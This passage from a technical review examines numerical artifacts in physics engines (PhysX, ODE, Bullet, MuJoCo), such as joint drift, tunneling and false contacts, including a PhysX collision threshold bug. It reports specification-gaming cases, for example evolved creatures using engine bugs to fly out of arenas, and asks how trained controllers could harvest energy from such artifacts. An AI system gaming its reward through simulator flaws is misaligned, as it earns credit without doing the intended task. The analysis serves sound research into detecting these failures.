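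Engines correct the gap the same way they correct overlaps. With ODE's default correction fraction of 0.2, the gap in this example levels off just under 2 mm. ODE's *Manual* advises against a fraction of 1 because internal approximations would still leave some of the error.

PhysX sets the fraction itself. NVIDIA's *1d Constraint Formulation* (2024) gives it as 1 for the projected Gauss–Seidel solver and 1/√N for a newer solver, TGS, which updates positions after each of its N position passes. The PhysX team warns that a higher fraction risks adding energy. They chose the lower value for TGS because removing the whole error in one pass would take a large temporary velocity. That velocity would spread to other constraints and make friction too strong, so an error in a knee could give the foot too much grip.

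Joints separate further when the solver stops early. *Prevent robot going through obstacle showing unstable behaviour* reports that a robot's joints drifted apart after collisions during training in the robotics simulator Gazebo with ODE. More solver iterations and different correction settings did not help.

### What joint coordinates leave unsolved

Generalized coordinates rule out such gaps. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov give this as a reason to prefer them for robots. They developed MuJoCo, which uses these coordinates, but the argument is purely geometric. They also report that integration errors in these coordinates can change a robot's total momentum, which should stay constant when no outside force acts. This can happen because keeping momentum constant is a linear condition on the velocities of free bodies but a nonlinear one in joint coordinates.

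Joint limits and closed loops still need constraints. In a five-bar leg, for example, two motors at the hip drive two chains of links that meet at the foot. The engine cuts the loop at one joint, describes the links by the angles of the remaining joints, and adds a constraint that holds the cut ends together. Le Lidec and colleagues describe how simulators enforce this constraint on velocities and add a correction. The cut joint can therefore drift, as it would in maximal coordinates.

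### Past the joint limit

A joint can overrun its limit because it arrives too fast, because the limit is soft or because the solver stops early. The engine then drives it back by the same rule as for an overlap, at a speed of

ω = ERP · δ/h

where δ is the overrun. For an overrun of 0.05 rad, an ERP of 0.2 and a 5 ms step, the return speed is 2 rad/s, which no motor supplied. Bullet's *btMultiBodyJointLimitConstraint.cpp* (2013) contains this formula for robots in joint coordinates. That version can also handle large overruns separately, without adding the correction to the joint's speed.

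As with overlaps, the energy gained or lost depends on how the joint got past its limit. If the joint arrives at 10 rad/s and the limit acts only after the joint has passed it, the joint overruns by at most 0.05 rad in one step. It then returns at no more than 2 rad/s, with at most 4 percent of its original energy.

A cycle can gain energy if the solver stops early and the limit resists a slow push too weakly. Suppose the joint has an inertia I of 0.05 kg·m² and the motor pushes it 0.05 rad past the limit with an average torque of 1 N·m. The motor does W = 0.05 J of work. It then relaxes, the solver converges, and the joint leaves at 2 rad/s with 0.1 J. Damping with a coefficient d slows the joint by d/I for each radian it travels, so the cycle gains energy if

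½ I (ω − dδ/I)² > W

In this example, the cycle gains energy if d is below about 0.6 N·m·s/rad and loses energy above that. Without damping it gains 0.05 J, which hardly matters to a walking robot. But if the foot is planted and the limit moves a trunk with an effective inertia of 0.5 kg·m², the return carries 1 J, which could help the robot hop.

Joints do exceed their limits in models that people intend to train. In *Simulation disrespecting joint limits*, mccunnj described a robot with 24 joints in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robotics simulator built on PhysX. When another joint pressed a foot against the ground, the ankle bent past its limit. A respondent suspected that the solver needed more iterations. The limit held only after the user had repeatedly doubled the iterations, up to the maximum of 255. With ankle links 100 times heavier, 128 iterations were enough, but 32 were still too few.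 Small violations remained in training, and the user didn't report whether the controller benefited from them.

### Motors that fight other constraints

Some engines also treat a motor as a constraint. The user sets a target speed and a maximum torque, and the solver looks for the torque that reaches the target within one step. The ODE manual recommends this over a hand-written servo formula, which can become unstable. But for ODE's faster solver, which is inaccurate for robots on several legs, the manual recommends force-based motors instead.

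For example, suppose the joint above rests at its limit while its motor has a target speed of 10 rad/s into the limit. In each pass, the solver handles the limit first and then the motor. In the first pass, the motor applies the 100 N·m it needs to reach its target in a 5 ms step. In the next pass, the limit cancels that torque, so the motor adds another 100 N·m. This repeats until the motor reaches its maximum torque.

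The solver brings the joint to rest in two passes when the motor's maximum torque is 20 N·m, but needs eleven when it is 1,000 N·m. If it stops after ten, the joint passes through the limit at 10 rad/s and ends the step 0.05 rad beyond it. The motor uses much more energy pushing the joint past the limit than the limit later returns, so a reward that penalizes motor work would discourage this, but many simple rewards don't include that penalty.

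The order of the constraints matters because a solver that stops before converging satisfies the last ones best. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* describes an option that moves contacts with movable objects toward the end of the order and enforces the joint speed limit last. This reduces lasting overlaps, but it can also raise contact and friction forces when motors briefly drive joints too fast. The guide presents the stronger grip as a benefit, but a learned controller may be using a grip that the real hand doesn't have.

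ODE has a documented fault in which it may apply too much force for one step when a motor moves a joint away from its limit, making the joint jump. Lowering a setting called the fudge factor reduces the excess force, but too low a value can leave the joint stuck. Xue (2008), working on simulated robot soccer, found that this setting only partly solved the problem and planned to block motor commands that would take a joint out of range. A year earlier, a developer on the same project had reported on SourceForge that falls pushed joints past their limits and that ODE's restoring force then made the robot crash.

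In some engines, the motor's torque limit doesn't restrict the force that pushes a joint back within its range. For example, when a joint passes its limit in a copy of older Bullet code in LLVM's repository, the code replaces the motor's target speed with a correction speed and applies a separate maximum force.

### Robots that push on nothing

Forces between a robot's links come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cannot accelerate its center of mass or change its total angular momentum. A solver that stops early gets the sizes of these forces wrong but usually keeps each pair equal and opposite. However, it also leaves gaps in the joints, which can create a net torque. If a hinge has opened by 2 mm and carries 100 N at right angles to the gap, the two forces no longer act along the same line and together exert a torque of 0.2 N·m on the whole robot. A floating robot with an inertia of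 0.5 kg·m² would be turning at 23 degrees per second after one second.

Speed caps can have a similar effect. If the engine slows one link without an opposite change elsewhere, the robot's total momentum changes.

*Conservation of angular momentum issue in Isaac Sim and Isaac Labs*, a user report, describes unexplained rotation in a simulated robot with four five-bar legs that was learning to turn itself in zero gravity. A real body can turn itself by moving its limbs, as a falling cat does, but it stops turning when its limbs stop moving. After fast leg movements, about 30 percent of the simulated robots kept rotating at 2 to 5 degrees per second, and another 10 percent at 5 to 15. The controller failed to learn to hold the robot's final orientation, so the error hindered training instead of raising the return.

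The rotation had been much worse while a maximum speed of 1,000 degrees per second was set by accident. The legs regularly moved faster than that, so the cap probably caused part of the rotation. Changing the time step, solver, iteration count and motor model did not remove the rest. A gap at the cut joint of each leg would explain the remaining rotation, but nobody in the thread measured one.

Stopping the solver early can also unbalance the friction forces on a robot's feet. Suppose a 12 kg robot pushes its two feet outward against the floor, and friction should push back with 100 N on each. If the solver stops at 100 N on one foot and 90 N on the other, the robot accelerates sideways at 0.8 m/s² without taking a step.

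In *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, MrOCW reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid jumped and slid in Isaac Sim with no controller running. Switching to the projected Gauss–Seidel solver and turning off GPU physics helped. A respondent reproduced the problem and attributed it to the joint motors, which had very high stiffness and no damping by default. This explanation is plausible, but MrOCW never confirmed that softer motors solved the problem. MrOCW had also been training the robot to balance, and the trained robot slid until it fell.

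### The flying robots of PyBullet

The best-known reports of learned flight come from the forum for PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet. tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, describes a flying humanoid trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and a curiosity reward. Such rewards typically favor states the agent cannot yet predict, so they could lead it toward physics errors even when flying has no other benefit. A second user's robot shot into the air whenever it began to fall over. A third user was training a four-legged robot to jump, and it learned to fly, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity.

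Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, replied that the causes could include joint limits, excessive forces or torques, and too large a time step. He suggested lower torques and a smaller step. Nobody in the thread reported trying either or posted a record of the forces, so these reports don't establish the cause. Joint separation is an unlikely explanation if the users kept Bullet's default of simulating in joint coordinates.

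In another PyBullet thread, *Applying torque control makes object fly away from the secene*, m_kramar posted a script that launched a different robot, the four-legged Laikago, by applying a constant torque of 62 N·m to one joint. At 60 N·m the robot stayed in the scene. Shortening the time step from 1/300 s to 1/400 s also stopped the launch, which suggests a numerical cause, but a later user with the same problem found that changing the step didn't help. The script also enabled collisions between the lower legs, so it doesn't show that the joint was the source.

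In *What parameters to tune to stabilize collisions*, JJJK described a humanoid that suddenly flew off while making random movements near a door. Changing the time step, solver iterations and contact correction seemed to delay this but didn't prevent it. Another user placed the robot 200 m up in weak gravity and still saw very high speeds, which rules out the floor and the door as causes, but not collisions between the robot's own links.

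JJJK finally stopped the launches by loading a different description of the humanoid, with smaller collision shapes and with joint limits. The original had no joint limits, so a push back from one cannot have launched it. However, its limbs could fold into its body, and the correction of those overlaps could have thrown it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts a similar exploit, in which Karl Sims's creatures struck corners of two body parts together and an error popped them into the air.

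In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey evolved creatures in MathEngine, a commercial physics engine that used joint constraints with error correction. Some creatures moved with forces and speeds too great for the solver to handle in a 50 ms step. The solver failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart. They stopped evaluating any creature that reached very high speeds or triggered too many solver warnings. They identified how the joints failed, but did not describe a repeatable gait that used the failure to earn a higher score.

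No published study appears to have traced a learned controller's advantage to a joint limit or a drifting joint. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) shows how such tracing could work for contacts, by recording every physics step and replaying episodes with a different correction limit. A simpler check would work while a robot is in the air and touching nothing. If the simulator models no air resistance, the robot's center of mass should accelerate downward at 9.8 m/s² whatever its motors do. Any other acceleration is an artifact, and rerunning the same commands with joint limits, self-collisions and motor constraints switched off one at a time would help locate its source.

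## Missed, false and misplaced collisions

The contact solver can act only on the contacts that collision detection gives it. A body can pass through a wall if detection misses a contact, and the solver pushes apart bodies that never touched if detection reports a contact that doesn't exist. These errors arise before the solver starts, so solving the contact equations more accurately does not remove them.

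### How bodies pass through walls

A body moving at 5 m/s travels 2 cm in a 4 ms step. It can be in front of a 1 cm wall at the end of one step and behind it at the end of the next, without overlapping it at either point. This error is known as tunneling. Ordinary robots can move fast enough to cause it, since the tip of a half-meter leg moves at 5 m/s when the leg turns at 10 rad/s.

The body's size s along its path matters as well as the wall's thickness w. If the engine looks for overlaps only at the end of each step, it is certain to find one when

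v h < w + s

where v is the speed and h the time step. For a 5 mm fingertip, w + s is 1.5 cm, less than the 2 cm it travels, so the engine misses the wall in a quarter of approaches.

Even when an engine detects the overlap, it can push the body out on the wrong side. Engines usually push a body out by the shortest route, so a body whose center has passed the middle of the wall comes out on the far side. To rule this out, the body must move less than (w + s)/2 per step. In this example, a 2 cm foot always overlaps the wall but still ends up behind it in a quarter of approaches. A slow body can also get past the middle if something presses on it hard enough, which may be how the hide-and-seek agents forced ramps through walls.

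PhysX reduces the risk by creating contacts before shapes touch, once the distance between them falls below the sum of their contact offsets, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. The default offset is 2 cm per shape, so a body would have to move more than 4 cm in one step to skip that range.

### Continuous collision detection

Continuous collision detection looks for contacts along a body's path instead of only at the end of each step. The most accurate common method, a sweep, moves the shape in a straight line at its current velocity and computes when it first touches something. In a 4 ms step, a body that starts 5 mm from a wall and moves straight toward it at 5 m/s touches it after 1 ms. The engine moves the body to that point and can then sweep again for the remaining 3 ms.

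PhysX makes only one such pass by default and drops the remaining time, so the body stands still for 3 ms. This is rarely noticeable, but NVIDIA warns that a paper-thin object can lose time at nearly every step and slow down the objects around it. A controller rewarded for keeping a thin plate in the air could benefit from the slower fall. PhysX also leaves friction out of these passes by default.

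A sweep follows straight lines, so it can miss collisions caused by rotation. *Sweep-based CCD*, from the Unity game engine's manual, gives the example of a pinball flipper, which turns about a fixed end. A robot's leg moves in much the same way.

Speculative detection covers rotation too. It enlarges the region around each body according to its motion, collects every contact that could occur during the step and leaves the solver to prevent the collisions. But the engine chooses the region before the solver runs, so if the solver accelerates the body sharply, the body can leave the region and pass through whatever lies beyond it. Strong motors and jammed objects make such accelerations more likely.

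Speculative detection can also produce false collisions. Unity's *Speculative CCD* describes a ball that jumps while sliding across a row of boxes whose tops form a flat surface. Suppose a ball-shaped foot with a radius of 2 cm slides at 2 m/s over two such boxes. When its center is 1 cm short of the seam, the closest point on the second box is its top edge. The line from that edge to the center leans back 27° from vertical, so the solver treats the edge as a ramp. With a 4 ms step and no friction, the foot loses 0.14 m/s of forward speed and gains 0.27 m/s upward, enough to lift it 4 mm. The foot loses energy overall, but a controller could use seams in the floor to raise its feet.

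According to a reply in the forum thread *Speculative CCD & contact reports from passing objects*, false contacts are a minor problem because they usually don't affect the overall motion. They could still affect training if the reward counts contacts, since a hand that swept past an object might earn credit for touching it.

PhysX offers a method that needs less computation. It draws a line from a body's old center to its new one and moves the body back if the line crosses a surface. Small objects can still slip through a crack or a keyhole, and the method doesn't support the links of robots simulated in joint coordinates. Since version 5, PhysX has let users combine sweeps with speculative detection on the same body, which often works better than either alone.

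### Wrong directions, missing points and invisible surfaces

Contacts can also be wrong when bodies move slowly. Beker and colleagues point out that the quality of contact points and normals matters most near the sharp edges of meshes, where a tiny change in position can change which face is closest and therefore the direction of the contact force.

Too few contact points make a foot easier to tip or twist. Suppose a robot's foot is a square 10 cm on each side, carries 100 N and has a friction coefficient of 0.5 with the ground. Contacts at its four corners can resist a tipping torque of up to 5 N·m and a twisting torque of up to 3.5 N·m. A single contact at the center resists neither, unless the engine adds twisting friction. The robot could then spin on that foot almost freely, and a reward for fast turns would encourage this.

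According to a reply in the MuJoCo discussion *How to represent geometry correctly*, the main limitation of contact between two meshes is that it has only one contact point. PhysX's default contact generation method reuses contacts from the previous step and may generate fewer points than its older method, which can make tall stacks less stable when the solver makes too few passes.

The collision shape can also differ from the shape on screen, even after the designer cuts an object into convex pieces. If twelve such pieces form a round basket with an inner radius of 10 cm, each has a flat inner face that lies up to 3.4 mm inside the visible curved wall. A finger can push against this invisible surface, and a controller that relies on it for support won't have that support on a real basket.

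According to Newton's *Collisions*, the engine can store precomputed distances to a mesh's surface, which avoids cutting the mesh into pieces. It can also sample contacts across the whole touching area, which improves twisting friction and the distribution of force.

### A can that left its basket at 22 m/s

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, by a team at Tsinghua University, is the most detailed study of a false contact. The team tested more than ten controllers for robot arms on five benchmarks, standard sets of simulated tasks. In one episode, the controller LingBot-VA placed a 10 g can in a basket and let go. In one 4 ms step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, recorded a failure.

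The can gained 2.4 J, enough to lift it about 25 m. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happens between two frames. The team therefore built SimuGuard, which records the motor commands, positions, velocities and contacts at every physics step.

SimuGuard replays an episode by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded commands from the first step. In PhysX, a replay that starts from a saved state halfway through drifts from the original by millimeters to centimeters, because the engine keeps contact data that users cannot restore. In one test, replaying from the start exactly reproduced all 96 failures over 2.4 million steps.

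The tool can then repeat the episode with one setting changed 0.1 s before the can takes off. The two runs are identical until then, so any later difference comes from the change. Changing the setting from the first step would be less informative. When the team did this, even failures with no artifact turned into successes, because small early differences can alter the rest of an episode.

### The threshold that created the contact

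Across 99 artifacts in this task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket's wall when the can took off. But in the 35 episodes that the team traced, the two pieces were a median of 15 mm apart at the start of the step, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it, so it could not have entered the wall.

The error lies in PhysX's version of the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm, which searches for the closest points by repeatedly building small triangles and keeping the part nearest to the answer. A triangle whose corners almost form a line can cause numerical trouble, so PhysX 5.3.1 treats a triangle abc as a line when

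|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in meters. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so this rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm². The small pieces of a thin basket wall can easily produce such triangles.

When PhysX rejects a valid triangle, the search can stop early and return the wrong points. The engine may then choose a face on the far side of a piece. It then counts both the thickness of the piece and the gap between the can and the wall as overlap, and pushes in the reverse direction.

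PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². To test this explanation, the team ran PhysX's contact code on the recorded positions outside the simulator. The code reproduced all 20 of the false contacts they had traced when it used the old threshold, but none when it used the new one. Four real overlaps kept their depth. RoboTwin still had the old threshold because SAPIEN, the simulator it runs on, includes its own copy of PhysX 5.3.1.

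### How violently each engine removes an overlap

The false contact would do less harm if the engine removed the overlap slowly. Removing 21.5 mm in one 4 ms step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, by the exit speed formula given earlier. In the recorded episodes, the can's velocity changed by 4.4 m/s.

To compare engines, the team placed the can at rest in the basket in 300 poses, with no robot present. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

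| Engine and setting | Poses thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.9 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, correction limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, correction limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
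| MuJoCo, shorter time constant (8 ms) | 42% | 2.0 m/s | 3.8 cm |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed because they brought the solver closer to its target, which here was to remove the whole overlap at once. MuJoCo's advantage also depended on its settings, since a shorter time constant made it throw the can far more often. In a separate test with an overlap of about 2 cm, Bullet pushed the can out at 1.0 m/s by default and at 10.2 m/s with its correction fraction raised to 0.8.

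The starting poses in this test contained real overlaps, so the results show how each engine removes an overlap. They don't measure how often an engine reports an overlap that doesn't exist.

PhysX can also launch objects after a real collision. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and sank 32 mm into it. The light cube flew off at 63 m/s, nearly five times the fastest speed that falling could explain. Changing the threshold made no difference. MuJoCo did not launch the cube, and neither did Rigid IPC, a research simulator that guarantees no bodies intersect at the end of a step.

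MuJoCo can report false penetration depths too. In one episode, it reported that a mug was 243 mm inside a microwave's plate, although its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.6 m/s.

### What happened after the repair

The artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that involve baskets or bowls with thin walls. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures in these tasks, 40 contained an artifact. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. The benchmark skips any scene whose demonstration fails, so the artifacts also affected which scenes counted toward the score.

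The team then changed only the threshold and ran the controllers again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its results barely changed, with 719 successes out of 780 after the change and 721 before. A second controller, HyVLA, succeeded in 290 of 300 episodes after the change, up from 269.

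The repair also seemed to make the benchmark better at ranking controllers. Across five models, the rank correlation with tests on a real robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This result is fragile because it uses only HyVLA's first 100 episodes. HyVLA succeeded in 94 of them and ranked just below a model with 95. Its success rate over all 300 episodes, nearly 97 percent, would have put it above that model, and the benchmark's ranking would no longer have matched the real robot's.

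Other fixes had side effects. When the team limited PhysX's correction speed to 1 m/s for whole episodes, LingBot-VA succeeded more often on some tasks, but on one its successes fell from 18 to 10 out of 20.

A smaller contact offset reduces false contacts but gives less protection against missed ones. In replays, reducing the offset from 10 mm to 1 mm cut the number of can episodes with an artifact from 37 to 4. But with two 1 mm offsets, a body moving faster than 0.5 m/s can cross the combined 2 mm zone in one 4 ms step. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* suggests larger offsets for some troublesome collisions so that the solver can react earlier.

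### Objects in the floor and objects stuck to the gripper

SimuGuard also found that in LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states had objects inside the floor or a table, up to 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.8 m/s, but the objects came to rest before the controller started. The controller succeeded in 96.2 percent of the tested episodes that began this way and 94.8 percent of the others, so the error had little effect on the score.

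In RoboLab, a benchmark that runs PhysX on a GPU, some objects stuck to a gripper after it opened. The team flagged an episode if, half a second after opening, the object touched only the fingers and moved at least 10 cm with them. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The team checked 20 of the flagged episodes by eye, and in 10 the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. The team has not found the cause.

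If objects stick to the gripper, a controller could learn to carry them without holding them. But most of these tasks require the robot to let go, and only five of the 179 episodes flagged for sticking were successes.

### How far to trust the detector

SimuGuard's main detector flags objects that speed up suddenly after a contact. To be flagged, an object must exceed 0.5 m/s, change its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step and then travel at least 4 cm. The detector excludes motion that gravity or a push from the robot could explain.

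The detector's precision varied widely. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. Only 26 percent of the flags in RoboLab and 30 percent in RoboDojo, another benchmark, were real artifacts. Many false alarms came from ordinary events, such as a rack sliding on a table. The detector missed few of the artifacts it was designed to find. A reviewer found only one artifact in 200 unflagged episodes.

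The same thresholds would miss most of the exploits described in earlier sections. A foot that gains a millimeter at each tap, or an object that creeps through a grip at 5 mm/s, never accelerates sharply enough to cross them. The detector is suited to finding launches, so a controller can pass it and still get some of its return from artifacts.

### How much energy is on offer

In this study the artifacts mostly made controllers fail, and nobody showed that a controller had learned to seek them. The controllers had already finished training, and throwing the can out of the basket earned them nothing. LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 episodes that contained an artifact, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket. When the team replayed these episodes with a gentler correction, 10 became failures, so the artifact affected those results, but the successes look like luck rather than a learned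 skill.

False contacts are a danger in training because they give an object energy without the work needed to press two bodies into a real overlap. An object launched at 5.4 m/s gains about 15 J per kilogram, enough to rise 1.5 m. False contacts are also easy to find, since 37 of LingBot-VA's 90 attempts at the can task contained at least one artifact, even though artifacts earned no reward. If a policy were rewarded for the can's height, it would probably discover the launch through ordinary trial and error early in training.

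Repeating the launch might be harder, because some false contacts depend on both the can's exact position and data that PhysX kept from earlier steps. But two of the four that the team studied most closely also occurred without that data, so a controller might only need to bring the can to the right place to trigger those.

### Creatures that learned to use the gaps

In some older cases, a search did reward an escape or a launch. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of unintended solutions, includes a creature that Jesús Higueras evolved in 2015 and showed in a video titled *Genetic Algorithm Physics Exploiting*. The program was meant to find a creature that could stick to the ceiling, and it scored each one by its average height. The winner instead used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of the arena. The entry does not identify the engine or the bug. Either tunneling or a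 violent correction after the creature pressed itself into the ceiling could explain the escape.

The same list describes creatures simulated in the physics engine Box2D, from a 2019 video by the YouTuber Code Bullet. They pushed one leg into the other and slid along the ground instead of walking. The list attributes the force to the overlapping legs, but forces between a creature's own parts cannot move its center of mass, so the slide must also have involved friction with the ground or forces that failed to cancel.

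In *EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, 2026), a supervisor describes a student's experiment evolving soft robots in simulation. The score rose over the generations and then leveled off, as in a normal run, and only a video showed that the best robot had used a physics bug to fly away. The supervisor doesn't explain what caused the bug.

Nick Cheney's soft robots remain the best-explained case of a search exploiting a late collision. Researchers could test trained controllers directly with the two versions of PhysX in the Tsinghua study. They could reward a controller for the can's height, train it once with each threshold, and see whether only the old threshold produces a controller that sends the can upward without throwing it.

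## What comparisons of MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok measured

Comparisons of whole engines have mostly measured how accurately each one simulates a motion chosen in advance. Their results still help to predict exploits, because the engines make different kinds of errors. Training one controller with two versions of PhysX would be a narrower test, covering a single fault in a single engine.

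The solvers in this table mostly follow a list by Beker and colleagues. The last column gives the error most typical of each engine's design. Drake, DART and RaiSim appear because several of the comparisons include them.

| Engine | Coordinates | Contact model | Usual solver | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Generalized | Soft, convex relaxation | Newton's method | Contacts creep under load and lift when sliding |
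| Bullet | Generalized or maximal | Hard | Projected Gauss–Seidel | Wrong forces from unfinished solves |
| ODE | Maximal | Hard, with optional softness | Projected Gauss–Seidel | Joints separate, and grip depends on direction |
| PhysX | Generalized or maximal | Hard | Projected Gauss–Seidel or TGS | Overlapping bodies fly apart |
| Havok | Maximal, with a joint-coordinate option | Impulse-based | Closed source | No gyroscopic forces (as of 2015) |
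| Drake | Generalized | Soft, convex relaxation | Newton's method | Sliding contacts lift |
| DART | Generalized | Hard | Projected Gauss–Seidel or a direct method | Grip depends on direction |
| RaiSim | Generalized | Hard, round friction cone | Contact by contact | Sliding loses energy too slowly |

### Each engine against itself

Erez and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo, published a comparison of five engines in 2015. They built the same four models in each engine: a robot hand gripping a capsule, a humanoid writhing on the floor, a five-link chain, and 27 capsules falling in a heap. They compared each engine with itself because most of these motions have no exact solution.

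The reference for each engine was its own simulation with a very short step, 1/64 ms. Runs with longer steps, up to 32 ms, started from points along that reference, and the comparison measured how far the bodies strayed from it. These runs were short because once a simulation has drifted into a different state, moving differently from the reference may be correct.

MuJoCo deviated least, by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok deviated most. MuJoCo was also fastest on the three jointed models but slowest on the loose capsules.

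| Engine | Humanoid, steps per second | Capsules, steps per second | Longest step that held the grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 14,500 | 3,600 | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 3,800 | 5,200 | 2 ms |
| ODE | 9,100 | 23,700 | 0.25 ms |
| Bullet | 4,800 | 4,400 | 0.03 ms |
| Havok | 5,000 | 6,200 | Not tested |

In the grasp test, springs and dampers held the fingers closed around a capsule while the arm swung. The capsule stayed in the grasp in every engine tested when the time step was short enough, so dropping it at a longer step was an artifact. Each tested step was twice the one before, so the longest step at which each engine kept the capsule in the grasp is known only to within a factor of two.

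The engines used different servos in this test. MuJoCo computed the damping in the finger joints implicitly, while Erez and colleagues added explicit damping to ODE and Bullet. By the stability formula given earlier, explicit damping would make a 10 g finger segment 3 cm long unstable at steps above about 1.1 ms, even with a perfect contact solver. Part of MuJoCo's lead may therefore come from its servos. But Erez and colleagues doubted that implicit damping would let ODE use steps much longer than 1 ms, because engineers had trouble with grasping when they used ODE for a DARPA contest with a simulated humanoid.

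Erez and colleagues also simulated the humanoid floating without gravity or ground. MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta integrator conserved energy best. ODE conserved angular momentum well, probably because it treats gyroscopic forces semi-implicitly. The engines that use maximal coordinates conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo did, and their accuracy improved at longer time steps.

Comparing an engine with its own reference run cannot reveal an error that occurs in both. In MuJoCo, the formula for creep does not include the time step, so an object creeps through a grip just as fast at 1/64 ms as at longer time steps. For the same reason, the errors measured for PhysX and Havok did not include the effect of their missing gyroscopic forces.

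Erez and colleagues disclosed their interest in MuJoCo, which they developed, and focused on measurements others could repeat. They still knew MuJoCo far better than the other four engines, and all five have changed since. Bullet's joint-coordinate version was then too unreliable for any test with contact, but it is now the default in PyBullet.

Körber, Lange and colleagues, who had no business or financial ties to the simulators' developers, published a later comparison in 2021, *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning*. They had a simulated arm stack small cylinders in MuJoCo, PyBullet and two simulators that can run ODE, and measured speed and stability at time steps from 1 to 64 ms. They deliberately did not measure the accuracy of the engines' physics.

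### RaiSim's developers test its rivals

Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo, who developed RaiSim, compared it with Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART in SimBenchmark, a set of seven tests. For simple motions, such as a bouncing ball, they measured the error against an exact solution. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot, they checked whether the engines conserved energy and momentum, and measured how fast the engines ran.

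RaiSim ranked first in four tests: one with a single bouncing ball, two with many balls, and the speed test with ANYmal. Bullet did best on sliding friction, ODE on ANYmal's momentum, and MuJoCo with the Runge–Kutta integrator on ANYmal's energy. The results for ODE and MuJoCo are more credible because they agree with those of Erez and colleagues, and the two teams were promoting different engines. Earlier studies discussed in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) also found that no engine was best at everything.

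SimBenchmark's settings limit its usefulness as evidence about exploits. Kang and Hwangbo turned off error correction in RaiSim, Bullet and ODE because they wanted to compare the solvers alone and because the correction adds energy and momentum. Without it, bodies in Bullet drifted badly out of position. Few people would train a robot with error correction off, and the tests could not measure the energy that the correction adds, which a controller might exploit.

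ANYmal's feet slipped steadily under MuJoCo's default settings, so Kang and Hwangbo turned on its no-slip pass for the speed test. They left MuJoCo out of the elastic tests because it has no restitution coefficient.

### A cube that rolled once too often

Settings can change an engine's ranking from one test to the next. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* (Chung and Pollard, 2016) tuned Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE separately to match a cube rolling down a slope. The cube pivots on one edge until the next edge hits the ground. If it neither slips nor bounces, it keeps a quarter of its angular speed, and therefore a sixteenth of its rotational energy, because angular momentum about the new edge is conserved.

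Chung and Pollard tried many combinations of settings on 31 slopes and kept the best for each engine. MuJoCo gave the best overall match, with its damping ratio lowered from 1 to 0.5. When they then pushed the cube across flat ground in different directions, the same low damping made it bounce too much and land unpredictably. ODE gave the most regular results in this second test, with error correction off and unusually soft contacts. Raising the damping ratio to 1 in the Runge–Kutta version of MuJoCo made the flat-ground results more regular, but fewer of the slope results were correct.

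Some errors appeared only under particular conditions. In ODE, the cube rolled twice on a 21° slope when it should have rolled once, because the first impact removed too little speed. In MuJoCo with Runge–Kutta integration, the cube tipped over on level ground even though its starting speed was slightly too low to tip it. A designer who tested only a few slopes could miss such errors, but a controller rewarded for distance might learn to reproduce the angle or speed that causes them.

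The study used a modified version of the test software by Erez and colleagues, and MuJoCo's developers supplied a trial license and advice.

### Simulators against real impacts

A self-consistent simulator can still be physically inaccurate. Acosta and colleagues tested Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet against 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They fitted friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator to reproduce the tosses as closely as possible, then compared the remaining errors.

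The average position error was 13.5 percent of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9 percent in Bullet and 25.1 percent in MuJoCo. The average rotation error was 16.5° in Drake and Bullet and 21.7° in MuJoCo. MuJoCo was the least accurate of the three, although it had been the most self-consistent engine in 2015. The cube sank deeper into the table, stayed in contact longer and lost energy more slowly in MuJoCo than in the other two engines.

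Shortening the time step from 0.7 ms did not improve the predictions, so the remaining error probably came mostly from the contact models. Drake and Bullet usually reproduced low-rebound impacts well, but when the real cube bounced, the simulated cube sometimes slid instead and came to rest on a different face.

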